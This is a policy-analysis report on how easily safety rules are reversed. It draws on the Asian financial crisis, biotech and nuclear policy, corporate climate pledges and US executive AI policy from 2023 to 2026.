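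The closest study, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), is mostly about party conflict. Its survey, emailed to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, drew answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. The study also examined debates over four AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. It found broad support from both parties, even for fairly strict regulation. The survey is weak evidence by itself because its response rate was about 2%, but the debates supported the same conclusion.

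Their explanation is that AI had no circle of specialists of its own, so a bill's supporters could present it as being about whichever subject, such as insurance pricing or self-driving cars, was least likely to start a fight between the parties. The researchers call this *subsystem shopping*. It became harder as lobbying grew more organised and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Because no group had a monopoly on early AI policy, it doesn't fit the usual story of outsiders breaking one up.

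Britain fits the theory better. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI after powerful chatbots released in late 2022 and early 2023 led to talk of a threat to humanity. The image of the technology changed before the policy did, as the theory predicts. But this is one case, and Cheung analyses how people framed the issue without measuring the size of the change.

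Further work may at least measure attention to AI. *Who sets the AI Agenda*, a paper listed for a conference in April 2026, uses software to sort presidential and congressional discussion of AI into themes. In *The Death of Policy Process Theories*, Lemor doubts that such signals still mean what they used to, because theories like this one assume that people produce political information and that it reflects real public opinion. If AI systems write a large share of the messages that politicians receive, a burst of attention may no longer show that many voters care. The argument is conceptual, and an example of a law that passed this way would strengthen it.

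If the theory applies to AI, the incidents of 2026 may be the kind of shock that brings in new participants. Once attention faded, a new group of specialists would take over AI policy and work under whatever rules those participants had written in a hurry.

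## Comparisons across countries and earlier technologies

The financial crisis that spread through Southeast Asia in 1997, after Thailand stopped defending its currency, hit countries with fairly similar economies but very different political systems. Researchers can therefore compare how governments with few and many veto players handled the same emergency. They can also study safety policies for earlier technologies, some of which were reversed long enough ago to judge whether reversing them was right.

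### Four governments in one financial crisis

In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) compared Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia, and argued that investors face risks when a government has either very many or very few veto players. When many must agree, the government may fail to carry out changes it has already announced (*policy rigidity*). When one person or party decides everything, policy may swing from one position to its opposite (*policy volatility*). A graph of investor risk against the number of veto players would therefore be U-shaped.

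The table gives his count of veto players, with growth figures from the World Bank.

| Country | Veto players | Policy during the crisis | Growth in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | Strict austerity, then sudden reversals | −13.1% |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leaders) | Loose policy, then austerity, then loose policy again | −7.4% |
| Philippines | 3 (president, House and Senate) | Slow but fairly steady reform | −0.5% |
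| Thailand | At least 6 (the coalition parties) | Reforms announced but not carried out | −7.6% |

In Thailand, any coalition party could threaten to bring down the government by leaving. In March 1997 the finance minister and the central bank ordered ten weak finance companies to raise more capital within 60 days. Senior members of the coalition had interests in some of the ten and blocked the order, so the central bank lent the companies money to keep them open. By late July, emergency loans to just 16 finance companies had reached about 10% of GDP. By August the government had suspended 58 of the country's 91 finance companies, but the coalition's second-largest party kept preventing closures. Investors kept selling the baht, and the government fell in November.

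President Suharto of Indonesia needed nobody's agreement to change policy, and at first investors admired his speed. By the end of October 1997, his government had frozen its own spending for two weeks, agreed a rescue with the International Monetary Fund and closed 16 banks. But in the same period Suharto revived 15 big construction projects he had postponed or put under review. One of the closed banks belonged to his son, who soon announced that he had taken over another bank. The central bank first kept banks short of cash, then lent vast sums to failing banks, whose well-connected owners moved the money abroad. By the end of the year the currency had lost 54% of its value.

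Malaysia also had a single veto player, but two rivals competed to control it. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad restricted currency and share trading and refused to cut spending. In December 1997 his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, won approval for an 18% budget cut, and share prices jumped. By mid-1998 Mahathir was undoing Anwar's policy, and around the start of September he imposed controls on foreign capital and dismissed Anwar. One businessman complained of risk that nobody could quantify "because of the flip-flops".

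President Ramos of the Philippines could cut every department's non-staff spending by 25% on his own, but he needed Congress for a tax reform, which passed in December 1997 after several missed deadlines. The Supreme Court struck down his law deregulating the oil industry, and Congress passed a replacement in early 1998. The banks that failed held only about 0.25% of deposits, and the country's credit rating stayed steady. In Cox and McCubbins's terms, Thailand lacked decisiveness, Indonesia lacked resoluteness, and the Philippines had enough of both.

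Only four cases support this U-shape, and its low point depends entirely on the Philippines, which differed in other ways too. It had returned to international capital markets only in 1993, so its companies had less short-term foreign debt, and it had been reforming its banks since a crisis in the early 1980s. MacIntyre replies that the Philippines looked like the weakest of the four beforehand. *Euromoney* magazine gave it a credit rating of 62 out of 100 in 1996, against 71 to 80 for the others. But those ratings did not predict the collapse in the other three countries, so they are a poor guide to which economy was weakest.

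Haggard and MacIntyre (2001), in *The Politics of Moral Hazard*, describe a growing consensus that weak financial supervision contributed to the crisis by allowing heavy corporate borrowing and excessive risk-taking. That explanation applies to both Indonesia and Thailand, which are at opposite ends of the U. How to count veto players is also open to dispute. MacIntyre treats Malaysia's coalition of more than a dozen parties as one player because a single party dominated it, while *The Asian Economic Crisis and Bureaucratic Development* (2007) adds the bureaucracy to the veto player model as a formal actor.

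Thailand's next government is also a problem for the theory. MacIntyre suggests that no government under Thailand's system could have delivered the reforms, but this one, another multiparty coalition formed in the same parliament, permanently closed 56 of the 58 suspended companies in December 1997. Tsebelis's model fits this better, because it allows veto players to act quickly once a crisis has brought their views together.

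MacIntyre accepts that a sample this small can't provide strong evidence, and he expects his theory to be most useful for developing countries. It may still help with US policy on AI if applied to each policy instrument separately. A US statute needs the agreement of three veto players, as a Philippine one does, while an executive order needs only the president's.

### Constraints and investment in larger samples

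The political scientist Witold Henisz built an index of political constraints that covers many more countries. According to the Quality of Government Institute's *Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset*, the index counts the branches of government with a veto and assumes that their preferences and the status quo fall at random on a line. The index is lower when the same party controls several branches.

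In a simplified version, policy is stuck whenever the status quo lies between the two most extreme veto players. With n veto players, the chance of this is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), which gives 0 for one player, 33% for two, 50% for three and 71% for six. The second veto player adds 33 percentage points, while the sixth adds about 5. On these assumptions, a company or government that wants to prevent sudden reversals gains more from requiring a second approval than from any later one.

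Henisz (2004), in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, found that government spending and revenue were less volatile in countries with stronger checks and balances. This supports the left side of MacIntyre's U, but lower volatility doesn't necessarily mean better policy, because useful corrections add to volatility just as pointless reversals do. Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, found that his index of political constraints had a significant effect on growth, which is some evidence that constraints are beneficial overall. However, growth is a poor measure of whether a country corrects its safety rules in time.

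Part of the benefit may come through investment. *Institutions, Volatility, and Investment* uses data on Dutch multinationals from 1983 to 2012, broken down by industry and destination country. Countries with strong constraints on the executive attracted more Dutch investment, and adopting such constraints was associated with less volatile productivity growth. Because all the companies were Dutch, differences between investors' home countries can't explain the pattern.

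In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook followed companies through 248 national elections in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. Companies invested on average 4.8% less in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. The design is fairly strong because many countries fix election dates years in advance, so falling investment can't have caused those elections.

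The fall is much smaller than the halving of investment in Judd and Rothenberg's model. But most elections don't threaten the rules a particular company depends on, and some of the missing investment probably comes later, once the result is known. An auditor whose business depends entirely on one safety law would presumably react more strongly. Investor reactions to US policy on Anthropic's models, discussed under US executive policy, may show how much larger the effect is for a company the government singles out.

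### Genetic engineering since 1974

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses might create new diseases. The pause was voluntary, and scientists seem to have respected it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

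Very few people could block changes to the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. They were conditions on federal research funding, and the NIH director could revise them after consulting an advisory committee and the health secretary. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research by law, but passed none.

Specialists at a June 1977 workshop concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. By the early 1980s, after further revisions, most experiments needed no special approval.

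In hindsight, the case for the relaxation is strong, since nobody has traced a disease outbreak to this kind of research. It is less clear whether the original pause was a mistake. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter, but by then he knew how the experiments had turned out. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, the pause had quasi-option value because scientists used the time to plan tests that could settle much of the question. AI developers don't yet have a test as decisive as the mouse experiments for the risk that a model will escape human control.

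Of the cases here, this one best supports keeping early rules easy to change. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, relaxing them would have taken another statute. Even without a statute to protect them, the guidelines lasted just over 50 years before the agency published a draft replacement in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biological hazards while reducing the requirements for low-risk work. The public comment period ended on 19 October.

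### Germany's two nuclear reversals

Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, with the last reactors expected to close in the early 2020s. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition later extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, in a law that took effect in December 2010. The coalition had lost its majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, so it argued that the extension didn't need that chamber's consent.

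The Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes, and the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 30 June the lower house voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. The law was in force by August, less than five months after the accident and eight months after the extension. Germany has many veto players, but most of them supported the phase-out that summer.

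The Fukushima accident had provided little new evidence about German reactors. In May 2011 Germany's reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected against flooding and power failure than the Fukushima plant. Merkel argued that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. Her party also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

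Many economists think Germany's nuclear exit was a mistake. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that it cost about $12 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and their pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They found that this far exceeded even high estimates of the savings from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste. Supporters can reply that nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen, and that the real departure was the 2010 extension, since the 2011 law mostly returned to the 2002 timetable.

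The best evidence for the planning claim is what happened to the electricity companies. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court largely upheld the nuclear exit but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some losses, including investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

The second reversal was very hard to undo. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open only until April 2023. Their operators had spent a decade preparing to close and said they lacked the fuel and staff for a long extension. This is the process in Coate and Morris's model, except that companies had adapted to the end of an industry rather than its survival.

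### Pathogen research in the United States

Since 2014 the US government has repeatedly changed its policy on *gain-of-function* research, which gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing individual proposals.

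The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, partly because scientists and intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs that federal funding for risky research had continued.

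The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, weakening immunity to it and recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce such an outcome can be funded only after review by a new independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

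A government that can reverse a safety policy quickly may still be slow to replace it. President Trump could stop the 2024 policy on high-risk life science research in a day, but his officials took more than a year to write a new one. The new policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, but another passage gives departments until mid-January 2027. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects NIH suspended in June 2025 stay suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

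Almost nobody outside the executive branch could have blocked these changes, because the policies were mostly conditions on federal grants. This also limits the policies' reach. The U.S. Government policy states that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take a new statute. It also provides for a review at least every four years, but another president could replace it sooner.

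Earlier rules relied largely on lists of dangerous agents, while this one is based on what an experiment might produce. This should make it less vulnerable to drift, since it automatically covers newly discovered viruses, but also less predictable, because reviewers must judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI affects biology.

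It is still unclear whether these reversals corrected errors. The laboratory accidents of 2014 were new evidence, but no comparable discovery preceded the May 2025 decision, which came a few months after a change of president. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of such work who writes for a campaign group, welcomes the new prohibitions. Many virologists have argued that broad restrictions also hold back vaccines and pandemic preparation. Nobody has a reliable count of the outbreaks prevented or the treatments delayed, so the question can't be settled in hindsight, as it was for recombinant DNA.

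### Algorithms in welfare offices

Policies can also change through routine administrative decisions. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, examined six state and county systems that used algorithms for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud or finding people at risk of homelessness. He describes an *institutional ratchet*, in which ordinary politics shifts such systems from helping people towards controlling them, and argues that only outside force, such as a court case, a new law or a scandal, reverses the shift.

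His explanation is that officials can count the money saved and the fraud detected in time for the next budget, but can't easily show how much hardship they prevented. New York's labour department, for example, claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but couldn't document the figure during an audit by the state comptroller.

Dedyaev's main example of a reversal is Michigan's MiDAS system, which from 2013 automatically accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, wrongly in most cases. A legal settlement and a change in the law followed in 2017, Michigan's supreme court allowed claims for damages in 2022, and victims received a $20 million settlement in 2024. Dedyaev contrasts the single decision that started the accusations with the nine years it took to reverse them. But his table dates the automated accusations to 2013–2015, so most of the delay was in compensating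 people and changing the law.

The evidence for a general ratchet is fairly weak. Dedyaev chose the six cases to illustrate parts of his theory and coded them all himself, and only three of them moved towards control. He also counts any new law as outside force, so a legislature that fixes a system through its normal procedure can't be evidence against his theory. Washington state did this in 2018 and 2022, when it passed fairly inexpensive laws to support young people leaving foster care. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania kept its child welfare system almost unchanged through nine years of audits and criticism, which suggests that outside pressure often achieves nothing unless someone has the power to enforce it.

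Los Angeles County is a more useful comparison. Its system offers help to people at risk of losing their homes, and a false prediction means that someone gets help they didn't need. The county therefore pays for its own mistakes, whereas Michigan's mistakes took income from benefit recipients. Dedyaev found no move towards control in Los Angeles over four years. Researchers there also measured how much homelessness the programme prevented, which gave its supporters a figure to set against its cost.

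If the same mechanism applies to AI safety rules, it would probably push towards weaker ones. A developer can easily count the weeks a test delayed a release, but not the accidents it prevented. A testing rule might last longer if the agency in charge regularly published the dangerous faults its tests found.

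## How companies keep or abandon voluntary commitments

A company can drop a safety rule it wrote for itself without the agreement of a legislature or court. Research on firms outside AI gives conflicting impressions of how long such promises last. Sociologists have found that organisations are slow to change and often suffer when they try, but researchers who follow published promises have found that companies drop them easily, often without anyone noticing. Both findings can be right, because the first is about companies' habits and the second is about their promises.

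### Why reliable organisations change slowly

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained structural inertia, the tendency of organisations to resist change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for what they did. Organisations do this through routines and settled lines of authority, which also make them slow to change. Over time, unreliable organisations fail, so most survivors resist change.

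Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core features: its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. A change to one of these features requires changes elsewhere. If a chemical company replaces its main production process, for example, it has to retrain operators, find new suppliers and rewrite its safety procedures. For a while it is about as unreliable as a new company, and new companies fail more often than old ones. A core change can therefore raise the risk of failure even if it is a good idea.

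*Resetting the Clock* (1993), by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett, found that a major change at a Finnish newspaper raised its immediate risk of closing, and that the extra risk faded with time. *Labor Pains* (2001), by James Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton, studied young technology firms, which are closer to AI companies. When leaders changed a firm's employment model, more staff left, especially the longest-serving, and the firm later performed worse.

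Hannan and Freeman list stated goals among the features of an organisation that are hard to change, but they mean the purpose for which it recruits people and raises money. A target for 2020 is rarely that purpose, so publishing one doesn't necessarily make it durable. A developer would risk losing staff by dropping a safety pledge only if the pledge was part of why those staff work there.

### Standing by a bad decision

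Individual leaders may also stick with a failing course because they chose it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. All then heard that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

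Staw argued that people spend more to justify their earlier choice. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) adds that further spending often does offer a chance of recovering the loss, so one setback can start a cycle of spending.

The evidence since then is mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. But *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, pooled many more experiments and found that people responsible for the first decision tended to escalate more.

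Escalation of commitment could protect a safety policy or undermine it. A chief executive who wrote the policy may defend it even after it has stopped working, but one who championed a new model may release it despite bad test results. The second effect is probably stronger, because a company spends far more on a model than on a policy document. Deciding in advance which test result will stop a release may help, since nobody has a failing project to justify at that point. Escalation doesn't protect a policy from a new chief executive, who has no earlier choice to defend.

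### Climate targets that disappeared

Climate targets are a good test of how long published promises last, because many companies set them and they have deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported success and 88 (8.5%) missed their targets. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their target in an annual climate survey without ever reporting that they had met it. These figures exclude companies that had quit the survey.

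Some of the 320 had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements didn't mention its target for that year but listed new ones for 2025 and 2045. But Jiang and her co-authors could check emissions where a company had promised an absolute cut, and 63% of those vanished targets would have been missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 companies in total, or 28%, fell short, more than three times the reported failure rate.

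The press covered only 3 of the 88 failures. Share prices didn't move significantly in the three days around the news, and the companies saw no significant change in environmental ratings, media sentiment or shareholder proposals. However, when companies had announced the same 2020 targets, their ratings and media sentiment had improved significantly.

Admitting failure may even have hurt companies. Only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports that the researchers found from companies that had failed to meet their commitments admitted the failure. The press covered three of the failures, all of them among those 26. Shares in two of the three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around the time of the coverage. Two companies are too few to rule out other causes, but the pattern would give managers a good reason not to disclose failures.

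Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Many therefore seem to have dropped a target because they were failing to meet it, rather than because they had learned it was a bad target. This favours the planning claim, since being able to drop promises easily did little to help companies correct errors.

The companies reported the data themselves, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, although the results held without the industries it affected most. Targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions received more news coverage. The press watches AI developers closely, so AI safety pledges may also be harder to drop quietly.

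*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of those targets are at risk.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Companies sometimes make a promise together, which might help if they hold one another to it. The US chemical industry did this in 1989 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and over the following years the public turned against the whole industry. The main trade association made the code a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress. Nobody checked the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

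In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the code improved conduct, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and predicted what a plant of a given size and type would emit. They then scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that prediction.

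Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance, since outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful member from a careless one. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster.

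The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the code didn't help. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison rested on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their performance look worse. None of the analyses showed that the code made members improve faster.

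US nuclear power plants also had a voluntary safety body, and it had a better reputation. King and Lenox attributed this to the government regulator that backed it. The body twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and can find out what a company is doing.

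The chemical industry later moved in that direction, with a programme that included mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. A weak code can therefore become stronger, although this one took more than a decade.

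### How the banks' climate alliance came apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed less than a year after its first big US members left. Banks founded it in 2021 with UN backing and promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

In October 2022, Republican state attorneys general in the United States began investigating six big banks over their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, but the banks stayed. In November 2024, conservative state attorneys general sued the asset managers BlackRock and State Street, alleging that they had colluded against coal, and cited their membership of similar climate groups as evidence. TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* (2025) reports that the lawsuit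 and Trump's election soon pushed the big US banks out of the alliance. Six Canadian banks followed in January 2025, according to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down* (2025).

The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April it published guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. On 3 October the remaining members voted to close the alliance immediately and leave its guidance online. The equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its work in January. It survived, but Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that it no longer asks members to commit to net zero by 2050.

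One member's exit from a joint pledge can lead others to leave. Suppose one of ten banks leaves an alliance because of a lawsuit, a second will leave once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. All ten then leave. If the second bank waited for two exits instead of one, only the first bank would leave. The order in which the real banks left fits this kind of chain, but it would also fit political pressure that reached each country at a different time.

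Banks didn't necessarily drop their own targets as soon as they left the alliance. In March 2025, Wells Fargo was the only one of the six biggest US banks that had dropped its targets, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025). The Canadian banks had said they would continue their climate work alone. But TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a review of 36 large banks, found further retreat. Two of the Canadian banks, RBC and Scotiabank, had withdrawn targets for particular industries, according to an account of the review in Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* (2026). Campaign groups quoted in Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026) say the alliance's closure freed banks to weaken their policies. The pressure that closed the alliance could also have caused this retreat directly.

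The banks responded to legal risk and a new government; climate science had not changed between the election and the first exits. The planning claim would lead us to expect this of a policy that is easy to drop.

Competition law makes joint pledges especially fragile. King and Lenox note that the law often limits how far an industry group can punish members for breaking a shared code. The banking alliance required very little of its members, but US politicians still accused it of breaking antitrust law. AI developers that promised one another to slow down could face the same accusation.

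### What would hold a safety framework in place

Companies find it hard to change their routines, lines of authority and staff skills, but easy to change their statements and targets. A frontier safety framework begins as a statement. As with a climate target, the company sets its own thresholds and then reports on itself.

Parts of a voluntary commitment can become routine. If a developer hires a testing team, builds tools for it and plans every release around three weeks of tests, dropping the tests would mean reorganising people's work. A promise to pause development doesn't become routine in this way, because the company never practises pausing. Companies can therefore be expected to drop promises about rare emergencies more quickly than tests they run on every model, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge fits this. Inertia can also work against safety, since most of a developer's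 routines exist to build and release models quickly. Even a well-established test may continue after people have stopped acting on its results.

Contracts can make a company pay for breaking a commitment. The Italian energy company Enel had sold bonds whose interest rate would rise if it missed an emissions target for 2023. It missed the target, and the rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point. The increase did not depend on anyone noticing the failure or being outraged by it. A large customer could similarly make its payments to an AI developer depend on certain tests. But the customer could waive the condition, and the members of the public whom a dangerous model would harm have no say in the contract.

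*Disclosure law* has a more mixed record. European banks scored best in the TPI Centre's review, partly because EU rules require them to publish the emissions they finance. But Jiang and her co-authors found that 34% of targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. They suggest that companies under more pressure may drop a target rather than miss it publicly. If so, a disclosure law needs to cover what happens to old promises as well as current performance. California's SB 53 does some of this for AI by requiring developers to disclose when they weaken their frameworks.

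*Outside audit* addresses the problem that King and Lenox found in the chemical industry, where nobody could tell which members were keeping their commitments. It would help most if the auditor could see a developer's internal test results and report to someone who can impose a penalty. An auditor that the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss has little independence.

Any of these measures would also give companies a reason to promise less, which might be an improvement. Jiang and her co-authors found that companies which set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, possibly because they had seen that missing a target brought no penalty. If breaking a safety pledge did bring a penalty, some developers would publish weaker frameworks or none at all, but regulators and customers could rely more on the pledges that remained.

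## US executive policy on AI, 2023 to 2026

A president can drop a policy made by executive order almost as easily as a company can drop a pledge. Since 2023, federal policy on frontier models has consisted mostly of such orders, along with agency directives and voluntary agreements. The table lists the main decisions that were later changed or challenged, and the number of days before each change or challenge.

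| Decision | What happened to it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | 448 |
| Cancellation of a pre-release testing order, 21 May 2026 | Trump signed a revised version on 2 June | 12 |
| Ban on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | The government eased it on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June | 14 and 18 |
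| Request that developers withhold new models from British testers | The government had reportedly reversed it by 11 October 2026 | Not reported |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a defence procurement law, 3 March 2026 | A court in California struck it down on 27 August | 177 |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a supply chain law, 3 March 2026 | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September | Still in force |

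Congress could have overridden any of these decisions by statute but didn't. Doing so would have required two thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Courts intervened only in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the other cases, only the president's own officials and advisers, or companies that were free to refuse a request, could block a decision quickly.

### What outlived the 2023 order

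President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A finished rule would not have ended automatically with the order, so the delay made the reversal more complete.

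The order was unstable but its end was predictable, as with the notices on union membership that successive presidents revoked and restored. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and the November election gave developers 11 weeks' notice before the inauguration. No accident or test result prompted the change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful", but the order was in force for only 448 days, which was too short a time to produce much evidence of harm or benefit.

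Agencies had finished much of the work under Biden's order before Trump revoked it. By July 2024 they had completed every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). On 23 January 2025 Trump told officials to review everything done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy, but they kept more of it than the revocation might suggest.

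The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that in early 2026 the department announced agreements with frontier developers to test models at the center before release. These agreements were voluntary and didn't depend on Biden's order. Developers presumably also had their own reasons to want the government's help finding dangerous faults.

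The rules for agencies' own use of AI also survived in part. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a list of their AI uses, and test systems that could affect people's safety or rights. The April 2025 replacement keeps all three duties but no longer requires agencies to check for discrimination or let people opt out of AI decisions. Trump had first required the public lists in December 2020, and Congress put them into law in 2022, so they did not depend only on Biden's order. That may explain why measures that made AI use visible to the public outlasted changes of administration, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* found.

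What survived either applied to the government itself or relied on developers' consent. The main duty that the order had placed on developers disappeared.

### A testing order cancelled and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity, partly inspired by Mythos, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

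Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a leaked draft that mostly concerned the government's own defences against cyberattacks. It also invited developers to let the government and "trusted partners" examine their most capable models in a 90-day window before public release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough. Participation was voluntary, and the draft stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing.

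Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

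Sacks no longer held that post and had no formal power to block the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted Trump to sign it. Days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had called for mandatory testing. The president was the only formal veto player, so no one could have predicted from a list of such players which of these people would prevail.

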